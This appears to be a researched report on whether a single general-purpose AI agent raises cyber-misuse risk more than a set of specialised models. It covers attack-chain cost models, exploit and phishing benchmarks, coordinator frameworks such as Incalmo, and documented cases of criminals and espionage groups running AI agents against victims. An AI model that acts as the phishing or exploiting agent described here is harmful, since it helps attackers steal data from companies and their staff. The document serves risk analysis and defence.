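# Does one general-purpose AI agent raise misuse risk more than many specialised models?

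## What is being compared when one general model is set against many specialised ones?

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract or holding a conversation, without being rebuilt for each one. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all run on such models. A specialised model does one kind of task well because its developers trained it for that task from the start or further trained an existing model on it. Criminals can use either kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is less clear how much, if anything, attackers gain from having every ability in one model, since they might do just as well with several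 specialised ones.

Suppose an attacker wants to steal a company's customer records. The attacker first needs an employee's password, and then needs to exploit a flaw in the company's software to get from that employee's account to the records. Getting the password takes social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into revealing information or granting access. Phishing is social engineering in writing, usually by email. To exploit the flaw, someone has to read code, find a mistake in it and write a program that takes advantage of the mistake. The attacker also has to research the company beforehand and get the records out afterwards. The whole sequence, from research to theft, is called the attack chain. Its two main steps, deceiving people and exploiting software, require largely unrelated skills.

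A language model on its own only turns text into text. The attacker could ask one for a draft email, paste the draft into a mail program and press send, and the model would have touched nothing outside the chat window. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Given the goal of obtaining a password, an agent could look up the staff, write to one of them, read the reply and write again. What the agent is able to act on is its tool access: the internet, an email account, a computer on which it can run code, stored credentials, a means of payment. The scaffold is the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and links one step to the next. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the tools as part of the scaffolding. It is useful to keep them apart here, since an attacker can leave the scaffold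 alone and add a single stolen credential.)

How much an AI system helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could already do. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the system than with the other means available to them, and marginal risk is the risk the system adds beyond what existing tools and services already make possible. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the AI system with people who have some baseline, such as internet access without AI. That baseline is suitable for testing whether AI helps attackers at all, but comparing general with specialised models requires a baseline that includes the specialised models. If an attacker could rent one model for phishing and another for writing exploits, the marginal risk of a general model that does both is only the risk it adds beyond that pair. A study that compared the general model with a search engine would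 attribute to generality everything that AI of any kind contributes.

### Breadth, number and access

The phrase "one general-purpose agent" combines three properties that a developer or an attacker can change independently: how broad the model is, how many models or agents are involved, and how broad their tool access is.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy (how far the agent acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on both the agent's abilities and where it operates. They grade it from E.0, for a system that can only observe, to E.5, for one with comprehensive control over a physical environment. They contrast, for example, a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes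 trades worth millions of dollars. They argue that the profile of a single underlying model "may vary hugely" with the environment and the tools its operators give it.

Their grades don't fit the stolen password case neatly. A chat model whose emails the attacker sends by hand operates in what they call a mediated environment, where a human has to turn the output into an effect. An agent with its own email account needs no such human, but it doesn't handle physical objects either, so their scheme has no obvious place for it. The distinction still holds well enough, since both systems could run on the same model and be equally broad, yet only the agent can email the employee without the attacker's help.

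OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with a general model in September 2026, similarly separates the model's capability from the conditions of its deployment. OpenAI places Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

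The number of models and the number of agents also come apart, as the five arrangements below show.

| Configuration | Breadth of each model | Distinct models | Agents | How the attack might run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general model as one agent | Broad | One | One | The agent writes to the employee, then turns to the software |
| Many agents running copies of one general model | Broad | One | Several | One copy corresponds with the employee while others study the software |
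| Several different general models | Broad | Several | One or more | The attacker uses one company's model for the emails and another's for the code |
| Several specialised models | Narrow | Several | Several, or none | A persuasion model drafts the emails, a code model looks for the flaw, and the attacker carries results between them |
| A general model directing specialised ones | Mixed | Several | Several | The general model plans the attack and passes each job to a specialist |

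Tool access can be wide or narrow in every row. The single agent in the first row might have only a web browser, while the specialised models in the fourth might together hold every credential the attacker has stolen. So if an agent with a general model and a full set of credentials did great damage, that result alone does not show whether the model or the credentials were responsible.

The first two rows can be settings of one product. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), customers can run the model as a single agent or in a multi-agent mode, where subagents work under their own instructions. xAI tested refusals of harmful chat requests in both modes and found almost no violations in either. But it measured the model's hacking and manipulation abilities only in single-agent mode, so the card doesn't show whether the number of agents changes what an attacker could do.

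Counting models is hard in practice because products and models don't always correspond one to one. ChatGPT, which most people would describe as one AI, combines several models of different sizes in one chat interface. Conversely, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products built on one model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that define a model). Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with looser safeguards, to vetted organisations. Fable's safeguards also make it narrower in ordinary use than the underlying model.

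Breadth is a matter of degree as well. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives systems that play chess or classify species as examples of narrow AI, but these would not help anyone phish an employee. The specialised models that could help this attacker are language models that were first trained broadly and then went through post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour or sharpen one ability. Such a model usually keeps some of its earlier range, so a "specialised" model in this debate tends to be one that is much better at one thing but can usually do other things too.

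### An attacker's choice and a society's choice

Two different people might want to know whether generality raises the risk of misuse, and they need different answers.

One way to compare general and specialised models is to predict which an attacker would use. The attacker takes the supply of tools as given and picks whatever works, weighing skill, price, convenience and the chance that a provider (the company that runs a model for its users) notices and bans the account. Breadth may matter in that choice, since one tool takes less effort to learn and connect than several. But breadth is easily confused with raw ability, because the strongest models now on sale are general ones. An attacker who picks the strongest model will get a general one whether or not its breadth is useful, so evidence that attackers favour general models is weaker evidence that breadth matters than it first appears.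 A clean comparison would give the attacker a general model and a set of specialised models that were equally good at each step, with the same tool access, and test whether the attack went better with one than with the other.

Someone deciding which kinds of model a society should build and release is comparing a world where developers release a few general models with one where they release many specialised ones. The second world would still contain dangerous models. Companies want software that finds flaws in their own code, so someone would presumably build a specialised model for that, and an attacker might get hold of it. A fair comparison also has to count the lawful uses lost in each world and how easily anyone could detect misuse. Some of these decisions are permanent, because developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run outside a provider's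 supervision.

The two answers can differ. If good specialised models for phishing and exploit writing are already cheap and easy to find, a new general model adds little for an attacker, so its marginal risk is small. But that risk is small because the specialised models are already available, so a society starting afresh could still have reason to prefer one design over the other. Conversely, a general model may be the most convenient tool on the market for an attacker, yet a rule against general models would achieve little if the attacker could assemble a substitute within a week. Marginal risk can also mislead a society choosing between the two designs. If every developer compares its new model only with what others have already released, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

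### From two models to one

Until about 2020, a single model that could attempt both halves of the attack was hardly practical. Developers trained a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tuned it separately for each job using thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that could attempt many tasks without this fine-tuning. The user described the task in ordinary words, often with a few dozen worked examples. Results were uneven, but one model could now translate, answer questions, do simple arithmetic and write news articles that readers struggled to tell from human work.

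Brown and colleagues also considered how people might misuse GPT-3. They listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and "social engineering pretexting" (inventing a false story to win someone's trust), but not exploiting software. They reasoned that many of these activities are limited by the need for a person who can write well, and that a model that writes well could lower that barrier.

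They did not think the danger was immediate. The team had watched online forums where people discuss fraud and malware. Since a burst of talk in 2019 about GPT-2, the previous model, it had seen few experiments and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts told them that the most skilled groups, often backed by states, showed no discernible change in their operations. One obstacle was reliability, because a disinformation bot that writes coherently 99% of the time still needs a human to catch the remaining 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow.

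A year later OpenAI built a separate model for code. GPT-3 could already write very simple programs, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public repositories and called the result Codex. On 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none. Specialising made a large difference at that time. GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included some code, did about as well on these problems as a version of Codex one-twentieth its size.

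The misuse analysis for Codex was separate too, and mostly reassuring. Chen and colleagues found that the model could write pieces of code that would fit into a malicious program but was not proficient at writing a complete one. It was worse than even rudimentary scanning tools at finding flaws in software. They judged that it did not materially lower the barrier to developing malware. This is a judgement about marginal risk, since conventional tools already did the job as well or better. They also tried Codex on phishing pretexts and found no advantage over ordinary language models, because the two domains are "fundamentally different". A footnote refers the reader to the GPT-3 paper for an analysis of those ordinary models. In 2021, then, the attacker after the customer records would have wanted GPT-3 for the email and Codex for the exploit, though Codex would probably have been little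 help.

Today's leading models do both. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on several suites of exploit-related tasks and reported that it had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released up to then. Anthropic also tested how well a version without safeguards could run an influence campaign on its own. The version scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, also sets capability levels for both cyber misuse and harmful manipulation.

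A general model that can both hack and persuade is not necessarily equally good at each. When xAI compared Grok 4.20 with the earlier Grok 4, the success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 43% to 53%, but the win rate in a persuasion game had fallen from 13% to 8%. In the game, one model tries to get another to say a secret word without using the word itself. xAI describes it as a particularly simple test, and it is quite different from persuading an employee to reveal a password. Still, a new version of a general model can improve at one step in the attack chain while staying the same or getting worse at another.

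## How could one model that does every task lower the barrier to misuse?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says that "AI has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Anthropic thinks the risk is more pronounced across the whole attack chain, where attackers can now work faster and with fewer resources, than in developing exploits at scale, which many commentators worry about most.

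But specialised models could cover the whole chain too, so the argument that one general model raises misuse risk more depends on what the attacker seeking the customer records would save by having every skill in one model.

### What the attacker might save

To misuse a model, an attacker has to find it, pay for it or steal someone's access, and then learn what it does well and badly. With a general model the attacker does this once, whereas with three specialised models they have to do it three times. A professional can spread the extra effort over many attacks, but it might put off someone who is merely curious.

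An attacker who uses specialised models also has to carry results from one stage to the next. Suppose the attacker uses a persuasion model to get an employee to reveal a password. The attacker must then give the code model details such as which account the password opens and what that account can reach. The attacker can copy text between windows or write software to do it, but either way details may be lost, and a beginner may not know which ones matter. An agent running on one model already has the whole exchange in its working record.

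A shared record can also improve the individual stages of an attack. If the agent learns during its research that the company has just changed payroll provider, it can write an email that fits that change and also look for flaws in the new payroll software. An attacker using separate models might not think to give that fact to both.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models could make it profitable to tailor attacks to many victims at once. Attackers have had to choose between tailoring an attack to one valuable target and running a generic attack on many, because tailoring takes human time. The team tested part of this idea on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords with a precision above 95%, while a conventional scanning tool found about 300 with a precision just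 below 70%. Without human help, a model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The models cost roughly $60 to $100 to run over the emails, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool.

Carlini and colleagues also describe, but did not build, malware that would read a victim's messages, pick out contacts over whom the victim has authority and write to them in the victim's style. The break-in would provide the material for the deception. One model could do both jobs. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) covers models that generate both emails and websites aimed at specific individuals. But two models that shared a file of notes could presumably do both jobs too, so the benefit comes from the shared context, and a single model is only the easiest way to get it.

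Someone who could write persuasive emails but not exploits used to need a partner, who would want a share of the money and could talk to the police. A general-purpose model can take that partner's place. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude to target 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Several specialised models could also have replaced partners, though, and this hacktivist's own software checked findings from different AI models. Most of the reduced need for partners therefore comes from AI of any kind, and a single general model only spares one person the trouble of managing several.

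A beginner may not know which partners or models to look for. Someone with a stolen password might expect it to give direct access to the customer records, and a model trained only for phishing would be little help if it didn't. A general model can explain the next stage and then attempt it. Anthropic reports that opportunistic criminals often gave the AI a general goal and left it to make sense of the victim's systems, which they did not necessarily understand themselves. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that such help with planning could increase the number of people capable of an attack, but they leave measuring this effect to future work. This mechanism depends on breadth more than the others do, because a person can't pick the right specialist model without knowing what needs doing.

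### A simple cost model

Let *A* be the cost of getting access to a model and learning to use it, and *H* the cost of a handover. Stage *i* of the attack costs *tᵢ* with the general model and *sᵢ* with a specialist. If access costs the same for every model, an attack with *n* stages costs:

- with one general model: *A* + (*t₁* + … + *tₙ*)
- with *n* specialists: *nA* + (*s₁* + … + *sₙ*) + (*n* − 1)*H*

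Using specialists therefore takes (*n* − 1)(*A* + *H*) more work, minus whatever they save on the stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access takes ten hours and a handover takes one. In a three-stage attack, the specialists would have to save the attacker 22 hours to be worth using. But the attacker has to get access to each model only once, so over 20 attacks the extra work comes to 60 hours, or three hours per attack, two of which go on handovers. By this calculation, breadth helps an amateur planning a single attack much more than a gang that attacks every week.

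An attack that is easy to mount is no use if it fails, and specialised models may do each stage better. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, on theoretical grounds, that a system of agents with different strengths suits the variety of real tasks better than one model trained to do everything. The size of that advantage in phishing or exploit writing has to be measured, so the figures in the following example are also invented.

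Suppose an attack has three stages and succeeds only if every stage does. A general model that gets each stage right with probability 0.7 has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 chance of completing the attack. Specialists that get each stage right with probability 0.8 would have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 chance, but they also need two handovers between stages. If each handover works with probability 0.9, their chance falls to 0.512 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.415.

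The specialists are still ahead, and would fall behind only if each handover worked less than about 82% of the time (roughly the square root of 0.343 ÷ 0.512). In a longer chain, the handovers have to be more reliable because there are more of them per stage. With ten stages and nine handovers, the break-even point is about 86%.

Faster retries can reverse the result. Suppose the attacker has to carry results between the specialists by hand, and can make only two attempts with them in the time it takes to make five with the general model. The chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.657⁵, or about 0.88, with the general model and 1 − 0.585², or about 0.66, with the specialists. Even with three attempts, the general model would have the higher chance, at 0.72. But if both options get the same number of attempts, the specialists are more likely to succeed. The general model's advantage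 in this example comes entirely from speed, and it would disappear if the attacker automated the handovers.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. The need for a person to catch errors, which Brown and colleagues saw as a limit on disinformation bots, therefore matters much less to an attacker who can discard failed exploits.

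### When stages and retries are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Murray and colleagues make a similar simplification in their models of nine kinds of cyberattack, where every step either succeeds or fails and the attack needs all of them. They point out that steps can affect each other. Good research on a target makes the later phishing email more convincing, and an attacker who leaks identifying information while breaking in may find it harder to stay hidden afterwards. A general model with a complete record could make better use of that research. It would also carry its mistakes forward, and an error about the company's systems could spoil every later stage.

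The assumption matters even more when an agent retries a failed step. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on six language models as they moved through a simulated company network. It distinguishes recovery from repetition, in which an agent changes the command or the tool but keeps the assumption that made the last attempt fail. In one run, where Claude Opus 4.5 chose its own path through the network, four of five AI judges named poor recovery as the main obstacle. Commands can also run without error but fail to produce what the next stage needs.

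An agent that misjudges its own progress is unlikely to notice the mistake. In these experiments, the same model acted and judged whether each action had worked. Another AI model scored those verdicts for caution on a scale from 0 to 1, giving verdicts of failure 0.92 and verdicts of success 0.70. The scores measure how well the model explained its verdicts, not how often they were right, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a model that does everything may have the same weaknesses when checking its work as when doing it, while an attacker using several models could have one check another.

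Suppose the general model always succeeds against 34.3% of companies and never succeeds against the rest. Five attempts on a randomly chosen company would then have the same 0.343 chance of success as one attempt, because repeating an attempt would never change the result. In practice, the chance of success within five attempts probably lies between 0.343 and 0.88, the figure for independent attempts. A defender who noticed the first failure would push the chance towards the lower end of that range. The network in Lohrasbi and colleagues' study had no active defender, so a failed attempt did not make later ones harder in this way.

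An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can avoid the problem by moving on to the next one. Trying the general model once on each of five companies yields 1.7 successes on average, compared with 0.83 from trying the specialists on two. Those averages hold even if the outcomes are related. The retry argument is therefore much stronger for opportunistic crime than for an attack on one chosen company.

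The example also overstates the general model's advantage by assuming it needs no handovers. A long attack can involve more information than a model can process at once, so the agent has to leave notes for its later sessions or pass work to copies of itself. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose agents saved target lists and stolen credentials between sessions, and whose lead agent divided work among many subagents. Details can be lost in these handovers too. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* named agents losing track of where they were in an operation as one reason fully autonomous attacks remained limited. Anthropic's September report shows that this limit has since loosened, with some groups of agents working against several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision.

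### Which stages hold attackers back?

The worked example treats the three stages as equally hard. If most of the difficulty sits in one stage, a single specialist that handles that stage could give the attacker most of the benefit. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, offer a way to find out where the difficulty lies. Their framework, developed at Google DeepMind, rests on what they call the cost collapse argument. They argue that advanced AI is dangerous in cyberattacks mainly because it could drastically reduce the time, money or expertise needed for stages that used to demand a lot. On this view, a high score on a hacking test matters only if the skill tested makes one of those difficult stages easier.

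The method has four steps. The team first selected seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The next step is to find the bottlenecks in each kind. Evaluators then design tests of whether a model can reduce the cost of those stages, and combine the results into a score for how much the model changes the cost of an attack.

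To check the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a median-skilled Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. Weaponisation, preparing the malicious program or other payload, took about 36% on average, and reconnaissance took about 19%. Delivery, when the payload reaches the victim, took about 8%.

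These figures only partly support the argument from breadth. If weaponisation accounts for 36% of the cost, a specialised code model that made it free would save the attacker 36%, while a general model that halved the cost of every phase would save 50%. A general model therefore tends to save more when costs are spread across phases. The experts' estimates were more evenly spread for major data breaches, such as the theft of customer records, than for other kinds of attack. For an attack that consists mostly of building one difficult piece of malware, a specialised code model would save more.

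However, the effort an attack takes an expert is a poor guide to what stops a beginner. A phase that takes a Google security expert one day might be impossible for someone who has never done it, yet it would count as only a small share of the total. Rodriguez and colleagues also list sophisticated social engineering among the traditional barriers, but the 50 challenges in their benchmark tested skills such as information gathering, malware development, exploitation and evading detection, not persuasion. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering either and had to extrapolate from technical tests. So neither study can show what an attacker gains from having persuasion and hacking in the same model.

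Rodriguez and colleagues tested only one model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. That result is long out of date, but the model's uneven performance is still instructive. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and about 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws. It would make sense for an attacker with a model like that to keep it and add a specialist for its weakest stage, rather than assemble a full set of specialists.

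### A general model as coordinator

Extending this idea shows a weak point in the case against general models. A general model could coordinate specialists without doing any of the stages itself, so the attacker would deal with one system and have no handovers to manage. In the worked example, a coordinator that raised the reliability of each handover from 90% to 98% would increase the specialists' chance of success from 0.415 to 0.49 and make their retries faster.

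*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of roughly this kind, built to help organisations test their own defences. A language model plans the attack in broad tasks, such as exploring a network or getting into a particular machine, and purpose-built task agents carry them out using established security practice. Separate software keeps track of what the system has discovered and which machines it controls. In tests on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, the system reached at least one critical machine or set of data in 37. The best earlier system, in which the model issued low-level commands itself, did so in 3. Both ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the gap comes from how the researchers divided the work. Today's models are much better at issuing commands directly, so a repeat of the experiment might well find a smaller gap.

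To design Incalmo's handovers, its developers had to decide how to split the attack into tasks and how the parts should share information. They did this work once and then published the code. Anthropic notes that publicly available attack frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffold that sophisticated groups had built for themselves. In the cost model, *H* changes from work that every attacker must do for every attack to work that someone else has already done once.

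Ordinary commerce may make specialised agents even easier to connect. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), also from Google DeepMind, expect many businesses to prefer cheap specialised agents to an expensive general model, with an orchestrating agent sending each task to whichever agent has the right skill or tools. They add that common communication standards could remove almost all the difficulty of connecting these agents. They are discussing a future economy of AI agents, not crime, but an attacker could use the same connections.

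An attacker who uses a coordinator still needs access to each specialist, unless a criminal service sells them as a bundle. Context can also be lost, because each specialist receives only what the coordinator includes in its request. If the coordinator leaves out the new payroll provider, the persuasion model can't mention it. Incalmo's specialists dealt with machines and known software flaws, so the experiment doesn't show that a coordinator could manage a conversation with a suspicious employee equally well.

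Breadth still matters despite this objection, because the coordinator is itself a general model. Someone who doesn't know the stages of an attack needs a model that does, and that understands the specialists' results well enough to act on them. But the coordinator need not be the best available model at persuading or hacking. Singer and colleagues found that the division into tasks mattered more than the size of the model, and that Incalmo succeeded in most of the networks even with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024. If such a small model is broad enough to coordinate an attack, attackers have had the necessary breadth for some time, and a new general model adds to the risk mainly by being better at the individual stages.

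## Do general models match specialised ones at exploit code, phishing and persuasion?

The worked example used an invented figure for the specialists' lead over the general model at each stage. A good way to measure the real gap is to train a general model further for one task and compare it with the original. OpenAI has published comparisons of this kind for finding and exploiting software flaws, and a large academic study did the same for political persuasion. The main phishing trial discussed below compared AI with human experts, so it shows how good general models are but not whether a specialised model would do better.

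### Exploit code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each tests one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does or exploiting a flaw in a website. The hardest level is meant for people with ten or more years of experience. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of these hardest tasks on average, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, passed 68.6%. The slightly older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 52.4% and 48.6% respectively.

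The order of the top two means little, since AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had earlier reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks. The trend is much clearer, because no model could complete a task at this level before April 2025. The test is also becoming too easy to measure further progress. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved each of the six longest tasks on every attempt, each of which would take a human expert eight hours or more.

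All four are general-purpose models, but they could still have had a lot of training in cybersecurity, so these scores don't show whether the skill came from general ability or specialised training. AISI raised the possibility that the skill is a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is better evidence for that idea. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and attributes any skill it has at them to general improvement. In one test, the model had to turn one of a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox into a working exploit, with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 4.8, the previous version, succeeded in 8.8% of 250 trials, and Opus 5 in 52.4%, about six times as often.

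Anthropic's stronger hacking model, Mythos 5, succeeded in 88.4% of the same trials. The two models were almost equal at the earlier step of finding flaws. When Anthropic asked them to look for new flaws in a large collection of open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%. But Opus 5 took full control of the program on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. General improvement seems to have advanced flaw-finding faster than exploit-writing. Mythos 5 is also a general model, so the remaining difference doesn't measure the value of specialising.

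The difference also shrank when AISI tested whole attacks. A full attack on its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged the model similar to Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside. Many of the weaknesses in these simulations are ordinary, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need the model that is best at writing exploits.

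General models have improved again since then. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The average success rate on simulated multi-stage operations rose from 27% to 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests the company reports.

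Astra improved more in some areas than in others. Its success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol, and neither model solved any of the hardest real-system challenges. An attacker using Astra would therefore have more reason to look for a specialist in evasion than in exploit writing. The test conditions also favour the models, because developers and government testers often switch off safeguards, and AISI's networks have no defenders who respond to an alarm.

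#### Dedicated flaw-finding tools

Before language models, people who wanted to find flaws automatically used fuzzers, which bombard a program with malformed inputs until it crashes, and static analysers, which search code for dangerous patterns without running it. Codex lagged behind such tools in 2021. By May 2026, leading general models could find a kind of flaw that those tools tend to miss, where the code runs as written but the developer made a bad assumption, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

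In Google's example, criminals planned large-scale attacks using a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. The developer had written an exception into the login process that let a user skip two-factor authentication. The exception doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer would miss it. A language model can infer what the login process is meant to do and identify that the exception defeats it. Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw. The exploit required a valid password, so it would have suited an attacker who could also get passwords by phishing.

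This comparison is with conventional software, not with specialised models, and Google gives no scores for it. It does suggest one way breadth could help with a narrow task, since understanding a developer's intention takes more than knowledge of security flaws. Google adds that the same models still struggle with large companies' complicated permission systems.

Mythos Preview did less well on curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI code scanners. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and that the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. However, curl is only one codebase and an unusually clean one, and its maintainers had already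 used the earlier scanners to remove the easier flaws. The report concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

#### A cyber model and its general parent

OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.5 for security professionals, so comparing the two is close to an ideal test. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the first version, released in May 2026, primarily to be more permissive, not to make it much more capable. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, that version scored 81.9% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

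A model sold as a hacking specialist may therefore offer only fewer refusals. That could be very useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show whether specialising makes a model better at hacking.

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed in June, was more capable as well. The Decoder, a technology news site, published OpenAI's scores for it:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
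|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws over a long investigation | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

Specialising helped on all three tests, and most on the last, where the cyber model produced about 50% more exploits than its parent. The small gain on CyberGym probably understates the benefit, because leading models already score close to the realistic maximum, which is why Anthropic has stopped reporting the test.

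Some of the gain on ExploitGym could still come from fewer refusals, since the full version is also designed to be permissive. The preview's result suggests that refusals barely lowered GPT-5.5's score on CyberGym, but a model might refuse more often when asked to write a complete exploit than when asked to reproduce a crash.

The advantage also did not last long. OpenAI later tested its models on finding serious flaws, proving they were real and writing good reports about them. The next general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat GPT-5.5-Cyber. It also beat its own specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI thinks this is because the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. An attacker has little use for a good report, so Sol's lead over its cyber version may not carry over to crime. But the result does illustrate how training a model for one part of a job can make it worse at another.

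#### Which specialists an attacker could have

OpenAI gives GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders whose identity it has checked. An attacker who wanted a specialised exploit model and couldn't steal access to one would probably have to start with a weaker, open-weight general model and train it further.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested for hacking at that point, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Running GLM-5.2 through the simulated network cost an estimated $46, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models it matched.

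Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, those American models gained full control of the browser component in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

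If training for exploits helped Kimi K3 only as much as it helped GPT-5.5, it would still be far behind the best general models. But a weaker model may gain more from specialising, and other models have overtaken both since July. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it might be good enough against a poorly defended target without extra training.

Some attackers specialise a general model without training it. Google observed hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude's coding tool that contains knowledge drawn from more than 85,000 real security flaws. With this material, the model looks for the kinds of mistake an experienced investigator would check first. Google does not say how much the add-on improves results. If it works well, an attacker could have much of a specialist's knowledge, keep the general model's other abilities, and have less reason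 to use a separately trained exploit model.

### Phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people who did not know they would receive them. The team recruited participants mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them at random into four groups.

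The control group received lightly adapted ordinary spam, and 12% clicked the link. In the group that received an email written by human experts, 54% clicked. The third group's emails were produced entirely by software built on two general models. GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. These emails also had a 54% click rate, and the rate was 56% when a human helped the AI.

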